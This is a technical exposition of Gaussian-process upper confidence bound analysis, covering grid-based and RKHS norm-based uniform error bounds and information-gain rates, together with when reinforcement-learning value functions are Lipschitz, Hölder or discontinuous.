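At round t the proof uses a grid with t²·d·b·r·√(log(4da/δ)) points along each side. Every point of the domain then has a grid point so close that f differs between the two by at most 1/t². The grid receives another δ/4 of the failure probability, shared over rounds in proportion to 1/t², and the chosen points z_t receive the remaining δ/2. Inserting the number of grid points into the union bound gives

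w_t² = 2 log(2π²t²/(3δ)) + 2d log(t²·d·b·r·√(log(4da/δ))).

A lemma in their appendix gives the second term as 4d log(t·d·b·r·√(log(4da/δ))), which does not match the grid count. The version above comes from their theorem, and *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) restates it in the same form.

Each logarithm contains t², so sharing over time adds 4 log t to w_t² and refining the grid adds 4d log t, for a total of 4(1 + d) log t. With a = b = r = 1, d = 2 and δ = 0.1, w_t is 6.5 at t = 10 and 9.8 at t = 1,000. At t = 1,000, the grid has about 4.2 million points along each side, and w_t² is 97.0, of which 55.3 comes from refining the grid and 27.6 from sharing over time.

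Srinivas and colleagues do not compute a and b, but rough values are enough. For the squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 0.5 on the unit square, the very loose slope limit from the 2019 paper corresponds to b = 4 and a of about e^3363. Even these values only raise w_t to 7.8 at t = 10 and 10.8 at t = 1,000.

The factor t² is also larger than the regret bound requires. Call the largest change in f between a point and its nearest grid point the gap. The next table compares other rates at which the gap could shrink, with a = b = r = 1 as before.

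| Gap at round t | w at t = 1,000 | Sum of gaps, 1,000 rounds | w at t = 10⁶ | Sum of gaps, 10⁶ rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 9.8 | 1.6 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| 1/t | 8.3 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 14 |
| 1/√t | 7.5 | 62 | 9.8 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 (fixed grid) | 7.8 | 10 | 9.4 | 10,000 |

On a fixed grid, the gaps add up in proportion to the number of rounds T and eventually dominate the regret bound. The bound's main term is proportional to w and grows at least as fast as √T. Gaps of 1/√t also add up to order √T, so they do not worsen the rate. With noise variance 0.01, the main term after 1,000 rounds is at least 984 under the published schedule. Changing the gap to 1/√t cuts this term by about a quarter and increases the sum of the gaps by only 60.

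### Which points the GP-UCB proof covers

It is easy to read the GP-UCB theorem as saying that |f(z) − μ_{t−1}(z)| ≤ w_t σ_{t−1}(z) at every point of a continuous domain. Srinivas and colleagues prove this for finite domains, and they state that the lemma fails for infinite ones. Their proof for continuous domains covers the chosen point z_t, the grid points, and the optimum z* by way of its nearest grid point, written [z*]. The regret bound needs nothing more:

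f(z*) ≤ f([z*]) + 1/t²
≤ μ_{t−1}([z*]) + w_t σ_{t−1}([z*]) + 1/t²
≤ μ_{t−1}(z_t) + w_t σ_{t−1}(z_t) + 1/t²
≤ f(z_t) + 2w_t σ_{t−1}(z_t) + 1/t².

The first line uses the slope limit on f, and the second uses the band at a grid point. The third holds because z_t maximises μ + wσ over the whole domain, including the grid. The last uses the band at z_t, which need not lie on the grid. Summing over rounds bounds the total regret by √(C T w_T² Γ_T) + 2, where C = 8/log(1 + 1/λ) and the information gain Γ_T is the most information about f that T observations can provide.

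At no step does the proof compare μ or σ at two neighbouring points. For a general z it therefore gives only

|f(z) − μ_{t−1}([z])| ≤ w_t σ_{t−1}([z]) + 1/t²,

with the mean and standard deviation taken at the nearest grid point. Yang (2023), in *Near-optimal Active Reconstruction*, adapts the method to choosing camera positions for 3D scanning and is explicit that the confidence bounds on the unknown surface are discretised in this way.

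A bound at z itself requires adding the continuity terms L_μ τ and w ω_σ(τ) from the single-data-set theorem. On the GP-UCB grid, these terms are small if the formula for ω_σ is tight. In the unit-square example at t = 100, with b = 4 and the huge a, w is 9.4 and every point is within 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ of the grid. The gap 1/t² is 0.0001, L_μ τ is about 0.0005, and w ω_σ(τ) is below 0.00001 with the kernel-specific formula. With the 2019 formula, w ω_σ(τ) would be about 0.96, which would make the bound too loose to be useful.

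When the data are noisy, σ_n has a positive lower bound, so a slightly larger w can cover this additive part. In this example σ_n is at least 0.01 everywhere, so raising w from 9.4 to 9.5 adds at least 0.001 to the bound, which is more than the extra 0.0006. The popular reading is nearly right here, but it needs the continuity argument and the slightly larger width. When the data are almost noiseless, σ_n can be close to zero at the observed points, and the additive part has to stay in the bound.

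### Adaptive sampling under a correct prior

GP-UCB chooses each point based on earlier observations, so the noise in the data influences where the next data come from. This is a problem for many statistical methods, but not under the Bayesian interpretation, because the posterior for given data is the same Gaussian however the agent chose the points.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior over f given the data does not depend on how the agent chose its points. The probability of a data set given f is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability of each observation given f and the chosen point, and the probability that the agent chose that point given the earlier data. The choice depends on f only through the earlier data, so the second factor is the same for every f and cancels when we normalise the posterior. This also holds if the agent randomises its choices, as long as the random numbers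 are independent of f and the noise.

For the same reason, the chosen point z_t needs no grid. It is random, but the data before round t determine it, so the pointwise tail bound applies to it directly. If we assign the whole failure probability δ to this bound, its width is only √(2 log(π²t²/(6δ))). At t = 10, the width is 5.4 for δ = 0.0001 and 3.8 for δ = 0.1.

The cancellation fails if the choice of points carries information about f that is missing from the data. For example, an operator might pick settings they already know to be good, and the standard posterior would not include that knowledge. Discarding observations because their values look wrong also changes the likelihood. Refitting the kernel's lengthscale after each round breaks the argument too, because the posterior no longer comes from one fixed prior. If f is a fixed function instead of a draw from the prior, adaptive sampling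 needs a different proof.

### Attempts to stop the width from growing

In practice, the theoretical widths make GP-UCB explore too much. Srinivas and colleagues tested it on random functions over 1,000 points between 0 and 1, with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds. The finite-domain formula gives w_t = 6.9 at the last round. They found by cross-validation that the algorithm did better with w_t² divided by 5, which reduces the final width to 3.1, but no theorem supports that smaller width.

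Takeno, Inatsu and Karasuyama (2023), in *Randomized Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound with Tighter Bayesian Regret Bounds*, draw the width at random in each round, which lets them use a smaller width and still have a proof. On a finite domain of M points, the one-sided Gaussian tail bound implies that, with probability at least 1 − u, the maximum of f is at most the largest value of μ + wσ with w² = 2 log(M/(2u)). If u is uniform between 0 and 1, w² equals 2 log(M/2) plus an exponential variable with mean 2. On average, the largest upper bound is then at least as high as the maximum of f, though it may be lower in a particular round. For M = 1,000, w² averages 14.4 in every round, whereas the GP-UCB formula gives 47 at round 1,000.

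This removes a factor of √(log T) from the bound on expected regret, but only for finite domains. On a continuous domain, M is the number of grid points, which must still increase, and the regret bound keeps its old rate.

The randomness is essential to this result. *Regret Analysis for Randomized Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound* (Takeno, Inatsu and Karasuyama, 2024) constructs a finite problem where a constant, non-random width leads to expected regret that grows in proportion to T. With two actions, for example, a few unlucky observations of the better one may push its upper bound below the true value of the other. With a constant width, nothing then raises that bound, so the agent may never return to the better action. A growing width eventually forces a return, and so does an occasional large random draw. However, Takeno and colleagues still need the average width to grow for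 regret bounds that hold with high probability.

A constant width can also work if f itself changes over time. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (Mandl and Kekkonen, 2026) studies a function that keeps a fraction √(1 − ε) of its value at each round and receives a fresh GP draw scaled by √ε. Old observations lose relevance, so σ rises again at neglected points and the agent returns to them. The proof uses a separate confidence statement for each round and bounds the loss in failed rounds by the range of f. With a = b = r = 1, d = 2, a failure probability of 0.1 per round and 100 grid points per side, a constant width of 5.2 is enough, and the gaps between grid points add 0.04 per round to the regret bound. But the confidence statement may fail in one round out of ten on average, so the guarantee suits only agents that can tolerate occasional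 failures. Total regret also grows in proportion to T. For the squared-exponential kernel, the average regret per round shrinks roughly as ε^(1/4) as the drift rate ε decreases.

Iwazaki keeps the growing GP-UCB width w_T and tightens the other factor in the regret bound. The standard proof bounds the information in the agent's observations by its maximum, Γ_T, which widely spread points nearly attain. But GP-UCB's points cluster around the optimum, and if all T were at one point, their information would be only ½ log(1 + T/λ). Using this clustering reduces the regret bound for the squared-exponential kernel from order √(T (log T)^(d+2)) to √(T (log T)²), where one of the two remaining logarithms comes from w_T². For Matérn kernels with smoothness ν, the regret is of order √T up to logarithms if 2ν + d ≤ ν². The common choice ν = 5/2 satisfies this in one dimension but not in two.

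These bounds hold with high probability, and their constants depend on the particular draw of f, such as how sharply it peaks. Iwazaki does not bound expected regret, because nobody has worked out how those constants depend on the failure probability. Clustering observations near the optimum lowers regret but loosens a uniform error bound, because σ_n stays large away from the optimum while w_t keeps growing.

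## When is a value function smooth enough for the argument?

The grid argument requires a finite Lipschitz constant L_f for the unknown function. When that function is Q*, nobody can measure L_f directly. But an engineer may know how fast the rewards and the dynamics change, and can then derive a constant for Q* if the dynamics do not drive nearby states apart too quickly. Many ordinary tasks have value functions with jumps, which have no finite L_f.

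### From rewards and dynamics to a Lipschitz constant

Let the distance between (s, a) and (ŝ, â) be ‖s − ŝ‖ + ‖a − â‖, which is at most √2 times the Euclidean distance. Suppose that the mean reward changes by at most L_r times this distance. The next state may be random, so its rate of change requires a distance between probability distributions. Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, use the Kantorovich distance, also known as the 1-Wasserstein distance:

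K(p, q) = the largest value of |E_p f − E_q f| over all functions f with Lipschitz constant 1.

The Wasserstein-1 distance between distributions p and q is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn p into q. For deterministic transitions, it is the distance between the two next states. The constant L_p limits how fast the next-state distribution, measured by this distance, changes with the state and action. If L_p = 1.5 and transitions are deterministic, two state-action pairs can lead to next states up to 1.5 times as far apart as the pairs themselves.

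If V has Lipschitz constant L_V, then V/L_V is one of the functions f in the definition. The expected next values therefore differ by at most L_V L_p times the distance between the pairs, and adding the reward gives

L_Q = L_r + γ L_p L_V.

For a fixed policy π, V(s) = Q(s, π(s)). If the policy's action changes by at most L_π‖s − ŝ‖, then L_V = L_Q(1 + L_π). Substituting and solving gives

L_Q = L_r / (1 − γL_p(1 + L_π)), provided γL_p(1 + L_π) < 1.

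Each Bellman step multiplies the Lipschitz constant by γL_p(1 + L_π) and adds L_r, so over repeated steps the constant settles at a finite value only if this factor is below 1.

For Q*, the factor 1 + L_π drops out, as the course notes *Lipschitz MDPs* show. The value of the best action in s is lower in ŝ by at most L_Q‖s − ŝ‖, and the best action in ŝ is at least as good. The maximum over actions therefore has the same Lipschitz constant as Q, and L_Q = L_r/(1 − γL_p). This helps because the best policy often switches abruptly between actions, which makes L_π infinite. The step assumes that ŝ offers the same action or one close to it. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) points out that V can be discontinuous when the set of available actions changes abruptly between neighbouring states, even if Q is continuous.

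The resulting constants are pessimistic. In the machine example, L_r = 2, L_p = 1 and γ = 0.8, so the formula gives 10, but the slope of Q* is at most 1.2 in either variable. The course notes give a bound of 60 for an inventory problem with γ = 0.9, where holding one unit of stock costs 2 per step. The true slope is at most 20, because an agent with an extra unit can place the same orders as it would without that unit and pay at most 2/(1 − 0.9) more.

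### When the condition fails

Let the growth factor G be L_p for Q* and L_p(1 + L_π) for a fixed policy. With L_r = 1 and γ = 0.99, L_Q is 100 at G = 1 and 10,000 at G = 1.01. At G = 1.02, γG is 1.0098, which violates the condition γG < 1, so the formula gives no finite bound. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, extend the formula to Gaussian policies but concede that the condition may be hard to meet in practice. Rachelson and Lagoudakis note that Q may still be Lipschitz when the condition fails, and that a bound obtained directly from Q is probably better.

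A task with a fixed number of steps needs no such condition. Without discounting, the constant at step t is

L_t = L_r + L_p L_{t+1},

starting from L_r at the last step. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2021), in *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the solution as a sum of powers of L_p. With L_r = 1 and 20 steps, it is 20 for L_p = 1, about 6,650 for L_p = 1.5 and about a million for L_p = 2. Exponential growth with the horizon is not always an artefact of the bound. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) constructs a task with two actions where any piecewise linear Q-function whose greedy policy earns at least 92% of the optimal reward needs exponentially many pieces.

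A finer grid offsets a large L_f, and w² grows only logarithmically with L_f. Even L_f = 6,650 is workable, since it adds about 2d log 6,650, or 17.6d, to w² compared with L_f = 1. Starting from τ = 0.001, w rises from 5.7 to 8.2 in two dimensions and from 12.4 to 18.1 in ten. A large constant matters far more when an algorithm uses L_Q to generalise from its data. Rachelson and Lagoudakis show that if the best action in s beats the second best by Δ, it stays the best within a distance Δ/(2L_Q) of s, so doubling L_Q halves that distance.

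For a discounted problem with γG > 1, a weaker kind of smoothness remains. A function is Hölder continuous with exponent β if its values at two points d apart differ by at most A d^β, where β is at most 1. Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, derive this for a fixed policy by following two trajectories that start d apart. The distance between them grows by a factor of G per step until it reaches D, the largest distance in the state space, after log(D/d)/log G steps. From then on the rewards can differ by L_r D, but discounting has by that time multiplied them by

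γ^(log(D/d)/log G) = (d/D)^β, with β = log(1/γ)/log G.

The earlier differences add up to the same order. In a deterministic problem the argument also covers Q*, because an agent starting at ŝ can copy the actions of one starting at s.

The grid argument still works with A τ^β in place of L_f τ, but a small β requires an extremely fine grid. The values in the table are for γ = 0.99, L_r = 1, D = 1, two dimensions and δ = 0.05, with τ chosen so that A τ^β = 0.1.

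| Growth factor G | Smoothness of the value | τ | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Lipschitz, constant 100 | 10⁻³ | 5.7 |
| 1.01 | Lipschitz, constant 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 7.1 |
| 1.02 | Hölder, exponent 0.51 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.0 |
| 1.50 | Hölder, exponent 0.025 | 3 × 10⁻¹²² | 33.5 |

The band does not change abruptly between 1.01 and 1.02, where the Lipschitz formula fails. At 1.5 the bound is still valid, but a band of 33.5 standard deviations is too wide to be of much use.

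Harder and Peitz also show that the exponent cannot be improved in general, by constructing a continuous-time system whose value function is exactly as rough as their bound allows. A simple discrete-time example is the logistic map, s′ = 4s(1 − s), with reward s. The dynamics and reward are both polynomials, yet the value function is nowhere differentiable when 0.5 ≤ γ < 1.

### Value functions with jumps

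Q* is continuous if the rewards and transitions are continuous, the same actions are available in every state, the domain is closed and bounded, and γ is below 1. A jump in Q* has to come from a discontinuity in the task itself, usually a goal.

Suppose a swimmer at a position s between 0 and 1 can move forward by any amount a from 0 to 0.1. Reaching 1 earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, nothing else earns a reward, and γ is 0.9. The movement s + a is smooth, with L_p = 1, but the value function is a step function. From s = 0.9 the swimmer can finish in one move, so V* = 1. From s = 0.8999 it takes two moves, so V* = 0.9. V* drops by a further 0.09 at s = 0.8, and so on. Q* also jumps in the action. At s = 0.95, moving by 0.05 is worth 1 and moving by 0.0499 is worth 0.9.

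Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021), in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces*, study a version of the swimmer example with a current and argue that such jumps are the norm in tasks with goals. They also show that if the agent can get from any state to any nearby one within k steps, and no reward is negative, the values of nearby states differ by at most a fraction 1 − γ^k of the larger. This bound can fail when there is a deadline, because the agent may not have time for the extra steps. For example, without discounting and with five steps left, the swimmer's V* is 1 for s ≥ 0.5 and 0 for s < 0.5.

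Refining the grid does not help, because the values of Q* at two points on either side of a jump differ by the full jump, however close the points are. The uniform bound itself is false in such a case. The posterior mean is continuous, so it takes nearly the same value at two points close together on either side of a jump of 0.1, and at one of them its error is at least about 0.05. Suppose the agent observes Q* 1,000 times at each point with noise variance 0.01. Then σ_n is at most 0.0032 at both, and a width of 5 allows an error of only 0.016. The frequentist reading does not cover this case either, because Bloor and colleagues assume that Q* lies in the RKHS of a continuous kernel, and every function in that space is continuous.

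Kinks are much less harmful, because extending the error bound from grid points to the gaps between them requires only a finite slope. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) lists minimum-time problems and bang-bang control, where the best action switches between extremes, as sources of value functions that are locally Lipschitz but not differentiable everywhere.

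### Smoothing by process noise

Random disturbances average the next value over a range of states, which can turn a jump into a gradual change. The Kantorovich distance does not capture this smoothing, because the distance between two Gaussians with the same covariance equals the distance between their means. Adding Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance to the dynamics therefore leaves L_p unchanged.

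The total variation distance does capture it. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If V takes values in an interval of length R, the expected next values differ by at most R times the total variation distance. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν in every direction, that distance is at most the distance between the means divided by √(2π)ν. If the mean next state has Lipschitz constant L_m, then

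L_Q ≤ L_r + γ L_m R / (√(2π) ν).

V need not be continuous, and the bound has no contraction condition. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses an argument of this kind, and *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling* (2020) obtains a constant that grows only linearly with the horizon. In the 20-step example with L_m = 1.5, rewards between 0 and 1, and ν = 0.1, the constant is 115, compared with 6,650 from the recursion. With ν = 0.001 it would be about 11,400, so the recursion gives the better bound. The method fails without noise because two distinct deterministic outcomes have total variation distance 1 however close they are.

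Transition noise smooths only the expected value of the next state, so any jump in the immediate reward r̄(s, a) remains in Q*. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) therefore assumes only that the expected future value is Lipschitz, which is a weaker requirement than Q* being Lipschitz.

The remaining slopes can also be steep. If the swimmer's movement has noise with standard deviation 0.003, the jump at 0.9 becomes a slope of about 13, while the staircase's overall slope there is about 1. Gottesman and colleagues see the same pattern in simulation, with noise equal to 3% of the largest action.

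*Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (Qi, 2026) analyses this smoothing for systems in continuous time. If noise acts in every direction of the state space, one Bellman update produces a function that is twice differentiable in the state but only Lipschitz in the action. The smoothing weakens as the time step shrinks. Making steps 100 times shorter multiplies the noise term in the bound above by ten, because the standard deviation of the noise per step scales with the square root of the step's length. *Continuous-Time q-Learning with Nonsmooth Value Functions* (2026) drops the smoothness assumption on the value function, which allows rewards that accrue only inside a target region, but it restricts the dynamics instead.

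### Pieces, coarse slopes and local constants

If the user knows where the jumps are, the grid argument can treat each piece separately. The swimmer's Q* jumps where s + a equals 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on, which divides the domain into eleven pieces. A kernel that equals zero between points in different pieces models Q* as a separate, unrelated function on each piece. Even if every piece needed as many grid points as the whole domain, the split would add only 2 log 11, about 4.8, to w². However, data from one piece can't improve the estimate in another, and in most tasks the agent would have to solve much of the problem to find the boundaries.

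Bloor and colleagues test a method that does not need them as input. Their synthetic task has a step in the final reward, nearly deterministic transitions and 150 random transitions per time step. If the estimate misplaces the step slightly, the targets on either side have errors of opposite sign, and the method assigns those targets a larger noise variance. This reduces the value error beyond the step to less than a quarter of what a single noise level gives, but increases the error in the region that contains the step.

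Gottesman and colleagues propose ignoring small distances by using a coarse-grained constant L_α, the steepest slope between any two points at least α apart. It is finite for every bounded function. The values at two points a distance τ < α apart then differ by at most L_α(τ + 2α). For the swimmer this bound is always more than 0.2, twice the largest jump, so its additive part cannot vanish. But the coarse slope can be more useful in practice. When they ran a Lipschitz-based exploration algorithm on their version of the task for 50 episodes, it earned the most reward with a constant of about 1, close to the coarse slope, and explored too much with larger constants.

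The Lipschitz constant can also vary across the domain, because the proof compares each point only with a grid point within τ of it. In the inventory problem, an extra unit is worth its purchase price of 1 when stock is low. Slopes near 20 occur only at very high stock levels, so a manager who never holds that much stock can use a smaller constant.

### The true function, the estimate and the prior's draws

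All of these constants describe Q*. The posterior mean has a separate Lipschitz constant, L_μ, which is finite whether or not Q* is continuous. When the condition on γ fails, Adamczyk and colleagues suggest estimating the Lipschitz constant of the learned Q-network. That estimate can serve as L_μ, but it cannot replace L_f, because a network fitted to the swimmer's data may have a gentle slope where Q* jumps.

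Draws from the GP prior have a third kind of smoothness, which depends only on the kernel. Under a squared-exponential kernel, the high-probability slope bound derived earlier for these draws would give the swimmer a finite L_f, although its true value function Q* has no finite L_f. The bound does not apply to Q* because Q* is not a plausible draw from that prior.

The same mismatch limits these remedies. Hölder exponents and coarse slopes repair only the step that extends the bound from the grid points to the gaps between them. The band at the grid points still relies on the prior, so draws from the prior must be about as rough as Q*. Draws from the roughest common Matérn kernel are Hölder continuous with any exponent below one half, which roughly suits the case G = 1.02 in the table. With γ = 0.8, the logistic map's value function has an exponent of only 0.16 near s = 0, which is too rough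 even for that kernel. A rougher kernel also makes σ_n fall more slowly between observations, even where Q* is smooth.

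## Can a bound on the function's norm replace the grid, and at what cost?

The grid argument uses smoothness to control the error between grid points. In the frequentist setting, the unknown function f is fixed and its RKHS norm is at most a known B. This norm bound jointly constrains the values of f at all points, so a proof can cover the whole domain without a grid. However, the confidence width then grows with the information gain Γ_n, and for rough kernels in many dimensions this growth can make the error bound useless.

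Suppose the observations are yᵢ = f(zᵢ) + εᵢ, and the agent may choose each zᵢ using everything it has seen. Assume that, given this history, the noise εᵢ has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with scale R, meaning that E[exp(ηεᵢ)] ≤ exp(η²R²/2) for every real number η. Mean-zero Gaussian noise with standard deviation R satisfies this, and so does any mean-zero noise between −R and R. Errors in Bellman targets generally do not, because they need not have mean zero.

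Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, stress that the GP is now used only to compute μ_n and σ_n. Its noise variance becomes a tunable regularisation parameter, usually written λ² in this literature, so the posterior formulas in this section contain K_n + λ²I in place of K_n + λI.

### One inequality for all points

Let φ(z) be the function k(·, z), which belongs to the RKHS. The reproducing property states that f(z) = ⟨f, φ(z)⟩ for every f in the space, so the error at z is the inner product of f − μ_n with φ(z). Define

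V_n = λ²I + Σᵢ φ(zᵢ)φ(zᵢ)ᵀ and S_n = Σᵢ εᵢφ(zᵢ).

The operator V_n is large in the directions that the data have explored, and S_n is the accumulated noise. The posterior formulas then become

σ_n(z) = λ‖V_n^(−1/2) φ(z)‖

f − μ_n = λ²V_n⁻¹f − V_n⁻¹S_n.

Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to V_n^(1/2)(f − μ_n) and V_n^(−1/2)φ(z) gives

|f(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ ‖V_n^(1/2)(f − μ_n)‖ σ_n(z)/λ ≤ ( B + ‖V_n^(−1/2)S_n‖/λ ) σ_n(z).

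The second step uses the triangle inequality and V_n ⪰ λ²I. The bracket does not contain z, so one bound on ‖V_n^(−1/2)S_n‖ covers every point of the domain.

### Bounding the noise

The number ‖V_n^(−1/2)S_n‖ is called self-normalised because V_n scales the noise in each direction by the amount of data there. To bound it, fix a function g and consider

M_n(g) = exp( Σᵢ g(zᵢ)εᵢ/R − ½ Σᵢ g(zᵢ)² ).

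This starts at 1, and each observation multiplies it by a factor whose mean, given the past, is at most 1. That is exactly what the sub-Gaussian condition says with η = g(zᵢ)/R, and it holds however the agent chose zᵢ. Now average M_n(g) over a Gaussian g with covariance I/λ². Completing the square gives

M_n = det(I + K_n/λ²)^(−1/2) exp( ‖V_n^(−1/2)S_n‖² / (2R²) ).

The average inherits the property that its expected next value never exceeds its current one. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative process with this property and a starting value of 1 ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n simultaneously,

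‖V_n^(−1/2)S_n‖ ≤ R √( 2 log(1/δ) + log det(I + K_n/λ²) ).

Let Γ_n be the largest value of the log-determinant over all choices of n points. This is twice the information gain in the GP-UCB regret bound, which includes a factor of ½. The confidence width is then

w = B + (R/λ) √( 2 log(1/δ) + Γ_n ).

Since one event covers every round, there is no need to share δ over time as the Bayesian GP-UCB width does.

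The averaging step can't be used directly in an infinite-dimensional RKHS, because no Gaussian there has covariance I/λ². In *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023) apply the finite-dimensional result to the first N coordinates and let N go to infinity. They trace the inequality to Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 thesis, which later work on kernels largely overlooked. Chowdhury and Gopalan proved their own version with a more complicated averaging argument, and Durand, Maillard and Pineau proved another in 2018.

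For the unit square and squared-exponential kernel used earlier, let R = λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If the observations are spread evenly, the log-determinant is about 62 for 100 observations and 154 for 10,000, so w is B + 8.3 and B + 12.7, respectively. If all 100 observations were at one point, the log-determinant would be 9.2 and w would be only B + 3.9. An agent can compute the log-determinant of its own data, so it needs Γ_n only when planning ahead. An earlier frequentist width from Srinivas and colleagues, √(2B² + 150 Γ_n log³(t/δ)) in the present notation, would be about 2,000 for the same 100 spread-out observations.

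The data do not provide B, and for some functions no finite B exists. In the machine example, Q* is a nonconstant polynomial, and the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel on the unit square contains no such polynomials. Every function in that space extends to an analytic function on the whole plane with the same norm. The extension is bounded because |f(z)| ≤ ‖f‖√k(z, z), but a nonconstant polynomial is unbounded on the plane. The RKHS of a Matérn kernel on the unit square does contain this Q*.

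### Data chosen independently of the noise

The √Γ_n term is unnecessary if the agent chooses its points without looking at the observed values. At a fixed z, the posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observations, with weights c(z) = (K_n + λ²I)⁻¹k_n(z). Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits*, show that the posterior variance splits into two parts:

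σ_n²(z) = (largest noise-free error at z over functions of norm 1)² + λ²‖c(z)‖².

The noise-free part of the error is therefore at most Bσ_n(z). The noise adds Σ cᵢ(z)εᵢ. If the points are independent of the noise, the weights are too, and this sum is sub-Gaussian with scale R‖c(z)‖, which is at most Rσ_n(z)/λ. The bound at z thus holds with probability 1 − δ for

w = B + (R/λ) √( 2 log(2/δ) ),

which does not depend on n.

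Making this bound uniform requires a grid again. The norm bound gives a Lipschitz constant, since by Cauchy–Schwarz |f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ B‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖, which for this kernel is at most B‖z − z′‖/ℓ. A grid of about n^(d/2) points has a resolution of order 1/√n, so f changes by at most that order between a point and its nearest grid point. For fixed λ, σ_n cannot fall faster than 1/√n, so a somewhat larger w covers this change. The union bound over the grid adds d log n under the square root.

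The estimate μ_n also fits noise, so its slope can grow like √n in the worst case. Allowing for this steeper slope takes about n^d grid points, and the added term becomes 2d log n. Either way, the width is of order B + (R/λ)√(d log n + log(1/δ)). *Open Problem* (Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi, 2021) gives the same form. In the example with 10,000 observations, a grid of 10⁸ points makes the noise term about 6.6, roughly half the 12.7 of the self-normalised bound.

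An agent can choose points one at a time and still keep them independent of the noise. For example, it can always sample where σ_n is largest, because σ_n does not depend on the observed values. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule to query a simulator and bounds the error of the learned dynamics at every state and action.

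### Why adaptive choice breaks the pointwise bound

When the agent does use the observed values, the weights c(z) depend on the noise, and Σ cᵢ(z)εᵢ need not have mean zero. For example, suppose an operator measures a setting once. If the result is above some threshold, which happens to equal the true value, the operator measures again and averages the two results. Otherwise, the operator keeps the first result. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation R, the estimate is 0.2R too low on average, even though the noise in each measurement has mean zero when the measurement is taken.

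Choosing points based on past observations was harmless in the Bayesian reading because the posterior given the data does not depend on how the agent chose its points. With a fixed f, the error has no such posterior, so the proof must allow for every way past noise could have influenced the choice. The self-normalised bound does this by controlling the noise in all directions of the RKHS at once. The log-determinant sums log(1 + eigenvalue/λ²) over the eigenvalues of K_n, so it roughly counts the directions in which the data outweigh the regularisation.

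One way to restore independence is data thinning, which Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026) use in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning*. In the simplest version, the agent draws Gaussian noise with variance R² for each observation, then adds it to the observation to make one copy and subtracts it to make another. If the original noise is also Gaussian with variance R², the two copies have independent errors. The agent can then choose its points with the first copy and compute the bound from the second. However, thinning doubles the noise variance in each copy and requires the agent to know the original variance.

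### How fast the information gain grows

Over n rounds of GP-UCB, the total regret is at most of order w√(nΓ_n). If this bound is sublinear (grows more slowly than n), the average regret per round falls to zero. With the self-normalised width, w grows like √Γ_n, so the bound grows like Γ_n√n. In the table, d is the number of state and action variables, ν is the Matérn smoothness, and the Matérn rows leave out logarithmic factors.

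| Kernel | Γ_n | w√(nΓ_n), self-normalised width | w√(nΓ_n), width for independent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | d log n | d√n log n | d√n log n |
| Squared-exponential | (log n)^(d+1) | √n (log n)^(d+1) | √n (log n)^(d/2+1) |
| Matérn | n^(d/(2ν+d)) | n^(1/2 + d/(2ν+d)) | n^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2, d = 2 | n^0.29 | n^0.79 | n^0.64 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2, d = 6 | n^0.55 | n^1.05 | n^0.77 |

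The squared-exponential entry for Γ_n is an upper bound. *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov, 2026) shows that the true order is smaller by only a factor of (log log n)^d.

For Matérn kernels, the regret bound of order Γ_n√n is sublinear only when ν > d/2. The common choice ν = 5/2 satisfies this with up to four variables. With six, the bound grows faster than n and is useless, because regret cannot exceed n times the range of f. Even if the agent spreads its samples so well that σ_n is of order √(Γ_n/n) everywhere, the self-normalised error bound is of order Γ_n/√n, which also shrinks only when ν > d/2.

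The last column is close to the best that any algorithm can achieve. *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (Ma and Scarlett, 2026) proves that, for every nonconstant continuous kernel on a closed and bounded domain, every algorithm has expected regret at least of order √(nΓ_n/log n) for some f under Gaussian noise.

### Increasing the regularisation with the amount of data

The rates in the table assume that λ is constant. Whitehouse and colleagues show that letting it grow gives a sublinear regret bound for every Matérn kernel with ν > ½. Their argument starts from the product

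w σ_n(z) = ( λB + R√(2 log(1/δ) + Γ_n) ) ‖V_n^(−1/2)φ(z)‖.

A larger λ increases λB but reduces Γ_n, which for Matérn kernels is of order (n/λ²)^(d/(2ν+d)). The two terms balance when λ² is of order n^(d/(2ν+2d)), the same order as Γ_n. With this choice, w stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors. However, σ_n falls more slowly because the larger λ overstates the noise in the observations.

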